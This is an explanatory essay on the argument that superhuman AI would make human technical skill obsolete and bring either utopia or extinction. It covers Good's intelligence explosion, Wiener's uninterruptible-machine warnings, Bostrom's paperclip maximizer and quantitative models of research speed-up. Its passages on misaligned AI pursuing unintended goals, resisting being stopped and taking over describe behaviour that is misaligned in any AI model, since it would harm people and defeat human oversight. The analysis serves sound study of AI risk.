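# The argument that superhuman AI would make human technical skill obsolete and bring either safety or catastrophe

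## What the argument says and where it comes from

An argument that has circulated since the late 1950s combines two predictions about artificial intelligence. The first is that an AI better than people at every kind of intellectual work would leave human scientists and engineers with nothing to add. The second is that the makers of such an AI would either get what they intended, on an enormous scale, or lose everything, as with the genie in folk tales. People who accept both predictions tend to conclude that the only technical problem worth solving in advance is how to make the AI pursue the right things. The argument has no single author or settled name, and some of the people who contributed to it accepted only parts of it.

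Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including science and engineering, at least as well as they can. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at practically all such work. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues ends its makers did not intend. Alignment in this sense is always with somebody, so an AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's plans is aligned even if they harm other people.

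### The argument in five steps

1. People can build an AI that is better than the best human beings at all intellectual work.
2. Such an AI would do any technical work better, faster and more cheaply than people, so human skill would add nothing.
3. What people then get from technology depends on what the AI pursues.
4. If the AI pursues what its makers intended, the gains are vast. If it does not, people die.
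5. Alignment is therefore the one technical problem that matters.

Step 2 is the obsolescence claim and step 4 is the two-outcome claim.

Step 1 does not specify a date. The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early reason to believe it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He pointed out that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were human. He inferred that the hard part should be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the equivalent of a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. Good was comparing the time evolution took with the money engineers would have to spend, and the two need not be proportional. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it more likely that it did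 not.

Step 2 combines quality, speed and cost, which can vary independently. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people already make brains more easily by the usual method. Good answered in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that anyone able to build such a machine could probably build a far cleverer one for twice the money. This is a decent reply about quality, but it doesn't establish what an hour of machine thought would cost. A machine could surpass every living engineer and still be too expensive to use on every bridge.

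If step 2 holds, step 3 is almost trivially true, because whoever does all the technical work decides what gets made. To describe the stakes, Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much (a "megakeynes"), but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative. Step 4 makes the stronger claim that the outcome must be either extremely good or extremely bad. This rules out an AI whose aims are slightly off and whose results are merely disappointing, as well as a misaligned AI that people catch and switch off.

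Steps 2 and 4 are independent. If an AI outclasses every living chemist and physicist, and people can notice and repair what is wrong with its aims, human skill may well be obsolete, yet misalignment kills no one. Another AI could be good enough at breaking into computers and planning campaigns to be lethal if misaligned, even though human skill still improves drug trials and telescope building. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other, although the two often appear together and each can make the other seem more plausible.

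Step 5 depends on both. If human work on medicine or energy still adds something after the AI arrives, that work keeps some of its value and alignment is no longer the only thing that matters. If people can survive a misaligned AI and correct it, alignment becomes one important problem among several. Step 5 is also slightly awkward because alignment is itself technical work, which by step 2 a superintelligence would do better than any human researcher. The argument therefore has to treat alignment as the one job that people must finish, or at least make enough progress on, before the AI can help.

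### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Someone who predicts that human skill will be obsolete may mean that AI would be able to make new discoveries without people. They may mean that people will add nothing to output, so that a laboratory with human staff produces no more than the same laboratory without them. Or they may mean that people will be unable to earn a living wage, because what they add sells for less than it costs to feed and house them.

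A hypothetical example shows the difference between being unnecessary, earning too little to live on, and adding nothing. Suppose an AI working alone would produce 1,000 useful results a year, and the AI and one human chemist together would produce 1,001. The chemist is not necessary for discovery, but she adds one result. Whether she can live on her wages depends on what that result is worth to a buyer. Adding nothing is the strongest of the three conditions, since a person who adds nothing is also unnecessary and gives employers no commercial reason to pay her. A person can be unnecessary, or paid too little to live on, and still add something.

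Step 2 makes a stronger claim than most of the early writers did. Good suggested in 1962 that human scientists "might have to take a back seat" in making discoveries. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines, wrote about wages. In *Cybernetics* (1948), in pages later reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he expected the average person to end up with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, but thought the skilled scientist might survive. A year later, in an essay that John Markoff described in the *New York Times*, he wrote that the routine factory worker could become "not worth hiring at any price". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he gave the economic reason, which was that workers who compete with slave labor must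 accept the conditions of slave labor. Wiener thus thought automation was likely to spare scientists, whose work Good thought machines would take over.

### Wiener and the literal-minded wish

Wiener brought the genie into the discussion and returned to it for about fifteen years. The *New York Times* commissioned his 1949 essay but never ran it. According to the archive site Monoskop (2013), an independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, found it among MIT's papers in December 2012. In the extract that Vice printed, Wiener warned that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance, and that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle. People could be humble and live well with the help of machines, he wrote, "or we can be arrogant and die". That already looks like a two-outcome claim, but for Wiener the outcome depends on how people behave,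 while in step 4 it depends on what the AI pursues.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture printed in *Science*, explained how the harm would come about. He began with a checkers program at IBM that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. The designer of such a machine loses track of many of the steps by which it reaches its decisions. The machine also works faster than people can follow, so they may be able to stop it but lack the information to know that they should. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

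Wiener drew the general lesson from stories. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy sets a broom to fetching water, cannot recall the spell that stops it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a father wishes for £200, and a man from the factory arrives to report that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really have. He said explicitly that a machine can outpace people at a task without exceeding their intelligence in any way, so his version of the danger does not depend on superintelligence or on human skill becoming obsolete.

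Wiener also told the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie, which he grouped with the others although it is a different kind of story. The monkey's paw gives the father what he asked for, but the genie has sworn to kill whoever frees him, so rewording a request would not help. An AI that carries out a badly stated goal to the letter and an AI that has acquired hostile or alien goals are both misaligned, but they need different remedies, and "genie" can mean either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later sorted genies into three kinds.

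In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener added an explanation of why wishes go wrong. Magic gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". People ordinarily avoid this problem by working in stages, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if it looks bad. A wish has no stages, and engineers give up the chance to turn back when they build the whole feedback process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree. This matters for step 4 because, on his account, a wrongly stated purpose becomes a catastrophe when nobody can intervene in time. That inability to intervene is a further condition and needs its own argument.

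The psychologist Steven Pinker has equated Wiener's warning about the "djinnee", a machine that learns and makes its own decisions, with what researchers now call the value-alignment problem. The comparison is fair, but Wiener did not have the idea that solving this problem would let people leave every other technical problem to machines.

### From "utopia or extermination" to the last invention

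That idea came from Good. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on perceptrons, the early artificial neural networks, and IBM issued the text as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Near the end he supposed that somebody had built, for perhaps $100 million, a machine good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow. People would hand all scientific and technological problems over to machines and would no longer need to work. The result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. These few lines contain both halves of the argument and something close to step 5.

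Good gave no reason why the outcome had to be one or the other. The passage is a closing speculation in a lecture about neurons and pattern recognition, and he immediately turned to how quickly the change might come. Since no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near the critical size, he thought the world might pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many superb ones. He welcomed work on ordinary computers because it would lengthen that transition and give people time to adapt. His dates were badly wrong. In the lecture he guessed about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, and in 1962 he predicted 1978.

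In the 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI ability grows fast because AI systems improve AI systems, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concluded, in a widely quoted sentence, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

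The sentence is often quoted without its proviso. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, ends the quotation just before it. An article in Gizmodo noted the habit and pointed out that the paper's opening line, in which Good declared that human survival depends on building such a machine early, is also left out. Dropping the proviso turns a conditional claim into a plain statement of obsolescence, because in the full sentence people can stop inventing only if the machine is already docile. The proviso is also a little circular. Good hoped to learn from the machine how to control it, but its advice is worth having only if it is already honest and cooperative, which is a large part of what control was supposed to secure. Elsewhere in the paper he mentioned the possibility that the human race would become "redundant",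 but he did not elaborate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these strands together in a 2003 essay, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and suggested, as Good had, that it might be the last invention people ever need to make. He then imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the owner's bankruptcy can no longer stop production. Bostrom also worried about an outcome that step 4 leaves out, a false utopia in which people get a world they would now call desirable but find that something essential has been permanently lost.

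Later writers have been cautious too. Muehlhauser (2012) examined the claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The word "could" makes this a claim about risk. Step 4 usually omits it, which makes the step much harder to defend.

### Who has held which half

A person can accept both claims, either one, or neither. Good came closest to accepting both, in 1959, but his remark that people would no longer need to work is weaker than the claim that they would add nothing if they did.

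Three years later, Good put forward the first half of the argument without the second. In the 1962 essay, machines take over the hardest problems of science, and medicine makes "giant strides every month". The troubles that follow are overpopulation, unemployment and possible conflict between an American machine and a Russian one, which he proposed to avoid by having a single machine under the United Nations. He did not mention extermination, but he did say that the machines would need to be properly "motivated", so the omission does not mean he rejected the two-outcome claim. An editor added a note doubting even the first half, because human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields by drawing on experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks weak, but the objection does not depend on it.

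Wiener took the danger seriously but rejected obsolescence, at least for people who think for a living. In 1960 he expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, even if that level kept rising. In 1964 he called it "palpably false" that automation would relieve people of difficult thinking. He reasoned that a goal-seeking machine will not seek our goals unless we design it to, and that its designers must foresee every stage in advance, whereas previously they could work things out as they went. More powerful automation therefore demands more human thought. A defender of the obsolescence claim can accept all of this and reply that it describes the work of getting the first such machine right. Once an aligned superintelligence exists, it could do this thinking for its successors, and Wiener's reason, which he did not extend to that case, would no longer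 apply.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind that so impressed Wiener, came nearest to an early rejection of both. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* quotes his 1960 reply, "A machine is not a genie." He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put in. The claim that it has no will counts against the hostile genie but hardly against the literal-minded one, which can do harm without a will. The claim that it produces only what people put in would, if true in a strong sense, keep humans as the source of everything new. But Samuel had given his program a procedure for learning from experience, and by Wiener's account such programs came to play better checkers than their programmers could.

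## The case that AI would replace human skill in every technical field

Good's ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, better than people at science. But the definition gives no reason to expect that anyone could build one machine to cover every field, or that its lead over people would be large. Later writers have tried to give reasons for expecting both, mostly by pointing to differences between computers and brains.

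### One set of abilities for all the sciences

People can do astrophysics and category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics, with brains that evolved for neither. Natural selection favored abilities that helped with other problems, and those abilities turned out to be enough for every science people have since developed. Defenders of the obsolescence claim infer that the sciences draw on the same general reasoning abilities. If engineers automate those abilities, AI becomes capable of chemistry, geology and bridge design together, and a single AI researcher can apply ideas from any of these fields to any other.

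A program that plays Go considers positions of stones on a board and needs no model of the physical world. Matching good scientists across an entire hard science is different, as is performing open-heart surgery in an ordinary, untidy operating room, because both jobs keep producing situations that no designer listed in advance. Engineers might be able to build a narrow machine for one of these jobs, but defenders of the claim expect them to build a general reasoner first, much as evolution produced general reasoners without first producing a specialist in each science.

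This is a decent argument that AI would reach every field eventually, but a weaker one that it would reach them all at once. Humans show that one kind of mind can learn all the sciences, but AI developers may build minds with a different mix of abilities. *The Problem*, a 2025 MIRI essay on the danger of superintelligence, predicts that weaker AIs will combine subhuman and superhuman skills in odd ways. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, allow that AI might become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general. Human skill would then lose its value field by field, perhaps over many years. This would not undermine step 2 of the argument, which describes an AI that is already better at everything.

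### Why people are unlikely to be near a ceiling

MIRI gives two reasons to think that AI would not stall at the level of the best human scientists. The first is that once people have automated a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people, as happened recently with board games and protein structure prediction. The second is that accidents of biology limited human intelligence. The human birth canal cannot widen much without making it harder to walk upright, which held back the growth of the brain, whereas a company that wants to give an AI ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. Evolution also never selected for scientific ability as such, and most people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Bostrom has suggested that humans are probably about the least intelligent species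 that could have started a technological civilization, and that they filled the niche because they got there first.

These reasons make minds above the human level look possible, but they do not show how much such a mind would gain from its extra intelligence. On this point, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, set out at length a better objection than any in MIRI's essay. Much of the reason people landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not is that there are far more people and they can talk, so knowledge builds up across generations. No single brain worked out how to use electricity. If the big gains came from crossing a threshold into language and abstract thought, which people have already crossed, then a cleverer machine might gain much less over people than people gained over chimpanzees.

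Yudkowsky disputed the extreme view, found in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, that any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable, which would make superintelligence impossible. He pointed out that some people never manage to understand linear algebra. With unlimited paper and patience, they could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulated a great mathematician and still not understand linear algebra. He was less confident about language, arguing only that such a young species is unlikely to be 99 percent of the way over every threshold of this kind. For instance, people cannot rewrite their own mental machinery or extend themselves onto new hardware, and a machine might do both.

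Yudkowsky also conceded that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within reach of human-level abstraction, which is to be expected because people imagined them. This leaves open the possibility that a superhuman AI would make the same discoveries sooner and few that people could never have made. Making discoveries sooner would be enough to support the claim that AI would make human technical skill obsolete.

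The argument requires an AI to have only one advantage over people. An AI that reasoned no better than a good physicist would still produce more if it ran much faster, or if it ran at the same speed in a hundred thousand copies. An AI would stay level with people only if it lacked every such advantage, so it is unlikely to reach human ability in a field and then stay there for decades. The argument is less persuasive about how much each advantage is worth, because thinking faster does little for a botanist who is waiting for seedlings to grow.

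### Speed, memory and copies

Modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, according to MIRI. An AI wouldn't necessarily think that much faster than a person, since one thought may take an enormous number of operations. Yudkowsky instead compared how many steps brains and computers can take in sequence. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything the brain does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work side by side. A 2013 computer processor could run about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would have reached only about 10^12 remarks.

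Discoveries build on earlier discoveries, so making researchers faster may help more than adding researchers. Nobody could have invented the transistor before electricity was discovered, however large the research staff. Intel does not double its research staff to get new chips in half the time. However, Yudkowsky had come to doubt that ever-faster hardware would drive much of AI's progress. The serial speed of processors had hardly risen since 2004, and the first advanced AI might be slow because it was already using a large share of the available computers.

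Another difference is working memory, the amount a mind can attend to at one time. A mathematician can keep only a few things in mind and relies on paper for the rest. An AI that could hold thousands of mathematical structures at once might notice connections that nobody working on paper would find. Nobody knows how many such connections exist, so the size of the advantage is a guess.

The ability to copy an AI probably matters more than either. Educating a chemist takes twenty years or more, and when she retires somebody has to educate another. Training an AI is expensive, but developers do it once and can then run the AI on as many computers as they can afford. Training currently takes far more computing power than running the result, so the computers that trained one capable AI could immediately run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and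 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that a single leading company already has enough computing power to sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems expert in AI research would cost about as much to run as today's systems, though the first ones might cost more.

Copies of an AI can also share what they learn. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, who voted on each move after four young chess stars made suggestions. The team played far better than its strongest individual members, but Kasparov still won after four months and sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky concluded that human minds combine badly. A team member who analyzed a position deeply could share her conclusions only in words, whereas an AI's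 developers could copy the whole state of its analysis to a hundred others and have each explore a variation. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussion, which weakens the example. Identical copies are also likely to make identical mistakes, so agreement among a hundred thousand of them may be little more reliable than the opinion of one.

### Why retraining would give no refuge

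Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, explains that this worked because human labor has always complemented machines. A factory owner who keeps adding machines without adding people to run them eventually stops getting additional output, so more machines meant more demand for workers somewhere. Displaced workers could find new work because there was always a job that no machine could do, and they could learn it before engineers automated it.

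People who lost work to earlier automation could retrain in another field or move into a new one. On this view, a general AI removes both options and leaves no good answer to the question of which skills to learn next. If a drug chemist loses her work to an AI and retrains in battery chemistry, the same AI can already do battery chemistry. If a new field opens up, the AI can learn it too, and once one copy has learned it, all the others can have the same skill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which AIs doing research spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that is five years old. A human doctoral student would have to compete with them after four years of study.

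Manual work might last longer. The definition of AGI covers intellectual work, and the Forethought paper compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. It anticipates a period in which AI scientists direct human workers in laboratories, until robots take over. A chemist who carried out an AI's instructions would still be useful, but her employer would no longer be paying for her knowledge of chemistry. Manual and technical skill overlap, however, because laboratory work and surgery depend partly on skilled hands.

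Comparative advantage might also preserve a role for human workers. A worker who is worse at everything can still be worth employing if the better worker's time is scarce. Copying an AI makes its time less scarce, but each copy still uses chips and electricity that could be used for something else.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI that thinks as well as a competent human researcher and ten times as fast. The copies work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000. In one year they do

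100,000 × 10 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 4.38 million

researcher-years of thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the number of working human researchers in the world at roughly ten million, so this one company would do more than two-fifths as much thinking as all of them. The copies are no cleverer than the people they compete with. Round-the-clock work accounts for a factor of 4.38, and the remaining factor of a million comes from speed and numbers.

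The pace of progress grows more slowly than research labor, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some discoveries have to wait for others. If it grows with the square root of labor, 100 times the labor makes a field move 10 times as fast. The company could supply that much labor to a field with 43,800 human researchers by putting all its copies to work there.

The square root is a cautious estimate of how progress grows with labor. Forethought's paper assumes an exponent of 0.75, so that 100 times the labor gives about 30 times the pace, and it cites some evidence that the exponent is above 0.5. For AI, the exponent might even be close to 1. Part of the apparent waste in adding human researchers arises because a growing profession draws in less able people, and copies of one AI would not get worse as their number rose. But copies that think alike may duplicate one another's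 work more than people do.

If the field's 43,800 human researchers stayed on, they would raise its total labor from 100 to 101 times the old level, and its pace from 10 to about 10.05 times. Together they would account for about half of one percent of its progress, where they used to account for all of it. One of them alone would add about one part in nine million. No employer would pay much for so small a contribution, but the calculation cannot give zero, because it treats an hour of human thought as a small amount of the same labor that the AI supplies.

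Anyone who claims that people would add nothing has to argue that working with them slows the AI down. A field moving at ten times its old pace would make forty years' worth of progress during a four-year doctorate. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as its human colleague loses the equivalent of ten minutes of human thought for each minute it spends explaining something to her. If briefing her and checking her work slow the laboratory more than her contributions help it, the laboratory does better without her. This seems plausible for theoretical work, but less so for a field biologist who notices something in a swamp that nobody has recorded.

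### The intelligence explosion and its condition

The worked example holds the AI's ability fixed. In Good's intelligence explosion the AI also improves itself, and Yudkowsky tried to work out what that would require. He introduced the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The corresponding question about AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

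Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes without claiming that physics settled which would occur. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain requires exponentially more work, and self-improvement soon dwindles. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up economic growth much as earlier inventions did, and the world economy contributes more to AI than any single system contributes to itself. In an intelligence explosion, an AI quickly uses its gains to improve its software or acquire more existing hardware, without waiting for a new chip factory. He thought human evolution supported the third outcome, because brains improved greatly without needing exponentially more time at each stage.

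Economists now usually write the condition as a small model. Let A be the quality of AI software and S the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

where α is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly the remaining problems get harder as the software improves. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It speeds up only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. At exactly 1 progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it slows. Each improvement has to make the next one easier by more than the problems get harder.

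Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers makes the work go 1.7 times as fast. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before, and the first doubling takes twelve months, then the second takes about ten and the third about eight. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, the second takes about fourteen months and the third nearly seventeen. AI improves AI in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

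*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same threshold of 1 in a model that separates cheaper AI from more capable AI. It reserves the word "explosion" for acceleration that lasts. This requirement is reasonable because many inventions help slightly with their own improvement. The Forethought paper's example is the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox designing the next photocopier, but the effect faded almost at once.

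The evidence on r is thin but mildly favors an explosion. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, using historical data on three areas of AI research, arrived at central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That last condition is demanding, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues also say that AI's contribution to AI research has not yet reached the threshold, though they think it is getting close. In 2025 the Forethought paper put the chance of a self-accelerating software loop at roughly even.

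The obsolescence claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If r were 0.8, and AI leveled off shortly after becoming better and cheaper than people at every kind of technical work, there would be no explosion, but people would still add as little as they did in the worked example, where the AI did not improve at all. An explosion could also begin before human skill became obsolete. Yudkowsky argued that one could begin with an AI that was excellent at computer science but still poor at, say, charming people, so human skill might keep its value in some fields while the explosion was under way.

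The claim that AI would make human skill obsolete holds only if AI is cheap enough for firms to stop hiring people. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, engineers can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but firms keep hiring people because people are cheaper to produce.

### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI would more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress, at the average rate of recent decades, in under ten years. The ten years begin when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, which the paper describes as likely within two decades of 2025.

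The calculation applies the same kind of equation as the model of AI software to technology in the whole economy, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, roughly its historical rate, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year. Making technology advance ten times as fast for ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. With these values λ/β is only about 0.3, so better technology in general would not set off an explosion by itself. The acceleration comes from growth in AI research effort, which is set outside the equation and for which the paper has two scenarios.

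| Growth after AI matches human research effort | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train AI | none | 2 times a year |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Computing power used to run AI | 2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| Total AI research effort | 5 times a year | 25 times a year |
| Increase over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

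The conservative scenario assumes no self-accelerating software loop but still gives more than three hundred years' worth of progress in the decade. Human researchers supply half of all research effort at the start, about a sixth after one year at these growth rates, and less than 1 percent after three years.

Research also requires physical labor and equipment, which the authors treat as about 30 percent of its inputs. To account for this, they cautiously raise the required growth in AI effort to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. (A later passage in the paper gives the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, which does not match its own table.) The adjustment assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment, with steadily smaller returns. In a footnote, the authors try a harsher formula, in which research becomes harder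 and harder to divide among more researchers. Ten million times the effort then raises the pace only slightly more than tenfold, and they admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially once they allow for problems getting harder. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a formula that nobody has tested at close to this scale.

The estimate is also an average across all of technology. The paper predicts the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and areas such as computational biology where researchers can use simulations. It notes that the total could reach a century's worth of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics made none. The estimate could therefore be right even if people who know how to run a drug trial or build a particle detector remained as useful as they are now.

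## The case that human work and physical experiments would still set the pace

The forecast of a century's progress in ten years depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment. Many critics of the obsolescence claim believe thinking can't make up for much of that shortage. Others argue that people would have useful work even if AI were better at everything, because the AI's time would still cost something.

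A limit on the pace of research does not by itself keep human skill valuable. Suppose a cancer drug takes six years to develop, however clever its developers are, because doctors have to wait to see which patients survive. An AI could still choose the drug, design the trial and interpret the results without help from an oncologist. Human skill keeps its value if people do some of the work that delays the rest, or if an AI costs more than a person for the same job.

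### When part of the work stays slow

Imagine a project that takes ten months, nine of them spent on tasks that AI can speed up and one on tasks that it cannot. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 months, so research moves about five times as fast. If AI does its share a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 months and research moves about nine times as fast. Even if AI does its share instantly, the last month remains, and research moves only ten times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, then

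speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

which can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

The effect on human workers depends on what fills the leftover month. If it is spent on decisions that only an experienced toxicologist can make, the whole project waits for toxicologists, and employers will probably pay them more. If it is spent waiting for cells to grow, nobody's skill becomes more valuable. By definition, the AI in step 2 of the argument can make the toxicologist's decisions, so once it exists, all that remains is physical work, waiting, and work that law or custom reserves for people.

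The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice they would change their methods if one input became very cheap. A chemist with almost free thinking at her disposal might plan each experiment for much longer and run fewer of them. To allow for this, let C be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimental work, both equal to 1 at the start. If research needs the two in fairly rigid proportions, its output might be

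Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/E)

A hundredfold rise in C then gives 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. No rise in C takes output above 2, because the experiments alone contribute 0.5 to the denominator. If thinking can easily stand in for experiments, the formula might instead be

Y = (0.5√C + 0.5√E)²

The same hundredfold rise now gives 5.5², or about 30, and there is no ceiling. The formula Y = √(C × E) falls between the two. It has no ceiling either, but each hundredfold rise in C multiplies output by only ten.

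| How thinking and experiments combine | 100 times the thinking | 10,000 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking and 10 times the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid proportions | 1.98 | just under 2 | 18 |
| In between | 10 | 100 | 32 |
| Easy replacement | 30 | 2,550 | 43 |

The equal weights are arbitrary, but changing them would not remove the ceiling in the first row. People who expect AI to transform science within a few years may agree with those who expect modest gains about how clever the AI will be, but disagree about which row describes research. The right row probably differs between fields, since mathematicians need few experiments and drug companies depend on them. The main estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes something like the middle row for technology as a whole.

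The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI would not have to replace experiments if it could supply more of them. It might design robots that run a laboratory all night, experiments that settle several questions at once, or simulations good enough to rule out most of the candidates before laboratory testing. The last column shows that with ten times the experimental work, output rises to 18 even under rigid proportions. How quickly this could happen depends partly on existing factories, which would have to build the first of those robots.

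Until the robots arrived, people who can run experiments might be more valuable than ever. Under rigid proportions, with C already at 100, doubling the thinking again raises output by half a percent, while doubling the experiments nearly doubles output. Hiring a careful technician would then add more than running another thousand copies of the AI. Her advantage would disappear as the robots improved, so if the reply is right, the robots would remove both the limit on the pace and much of the remaining demand for human skill.

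### Missing data and slow feedback

Aging is a good test of the bottleneck argument because progress seems to require so much information that nobody has, yet enthusiasts often promise that superintelligence would cure it within a few years. Generative AI learned from billions of examples of writing, pictures and music that companies could copy from the internet. No comparable collection of records shows what happens inside human bodies, in biochemical detail, across ages, sexes and genetic backgrounds, and privacy laws would make it hard to assemble one. Research papers about aging do not fill the gap, just as essays about music would not have been enough to train a model that composes.

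Feedback from physical experiments is also slow. A user can tell in seconds whether an AI-generated picture looks right, and developers have used many such judgments to improve their models. But a treatment for aging may take decades to show its full effects, including side effects that nobody thought to look for. If three ten-year trials each depend on the results of the one before, they take thirty years. Running a thousand other trials at the same time produces more knowledge but doesn't make the third result arrive sooner.

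The objection about data is partly mistaken, because not every AI would have to learn the way today's models do. Human biologists manage with far fewer than a billion examples, and a superintelligence could order experiments to get the data it lacked. Slow feedback is harder to avoid. One option is to study animals that give results quickly, such as roundworms, or zebrafish genetically altered to develop cancer within weeks. But results in a worm may not carry over to people, and someone eventually has to test whether they do.

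Simulating the body would avoid the wait, but Chinen's 2026 blog post, *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?*, explains why this is so difficult. Researchers have only recently learned to simulate how single molecules fold and interact, and a cell contains interactions among millions or billions of them. Chinen would change his mind about the prospects if a simulation could accurately predict a new drug's molecular effects in a living body, but he thinks this will be hard to achieve in five years. He is more hopeful about growing cells in dishes, where robots can change the conditions, measure the result and try again.

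Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, accepted many of these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* but still predicted very fast progress. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He rejected both the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He wrote that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a task when other inputs stay the same. For example, hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes.

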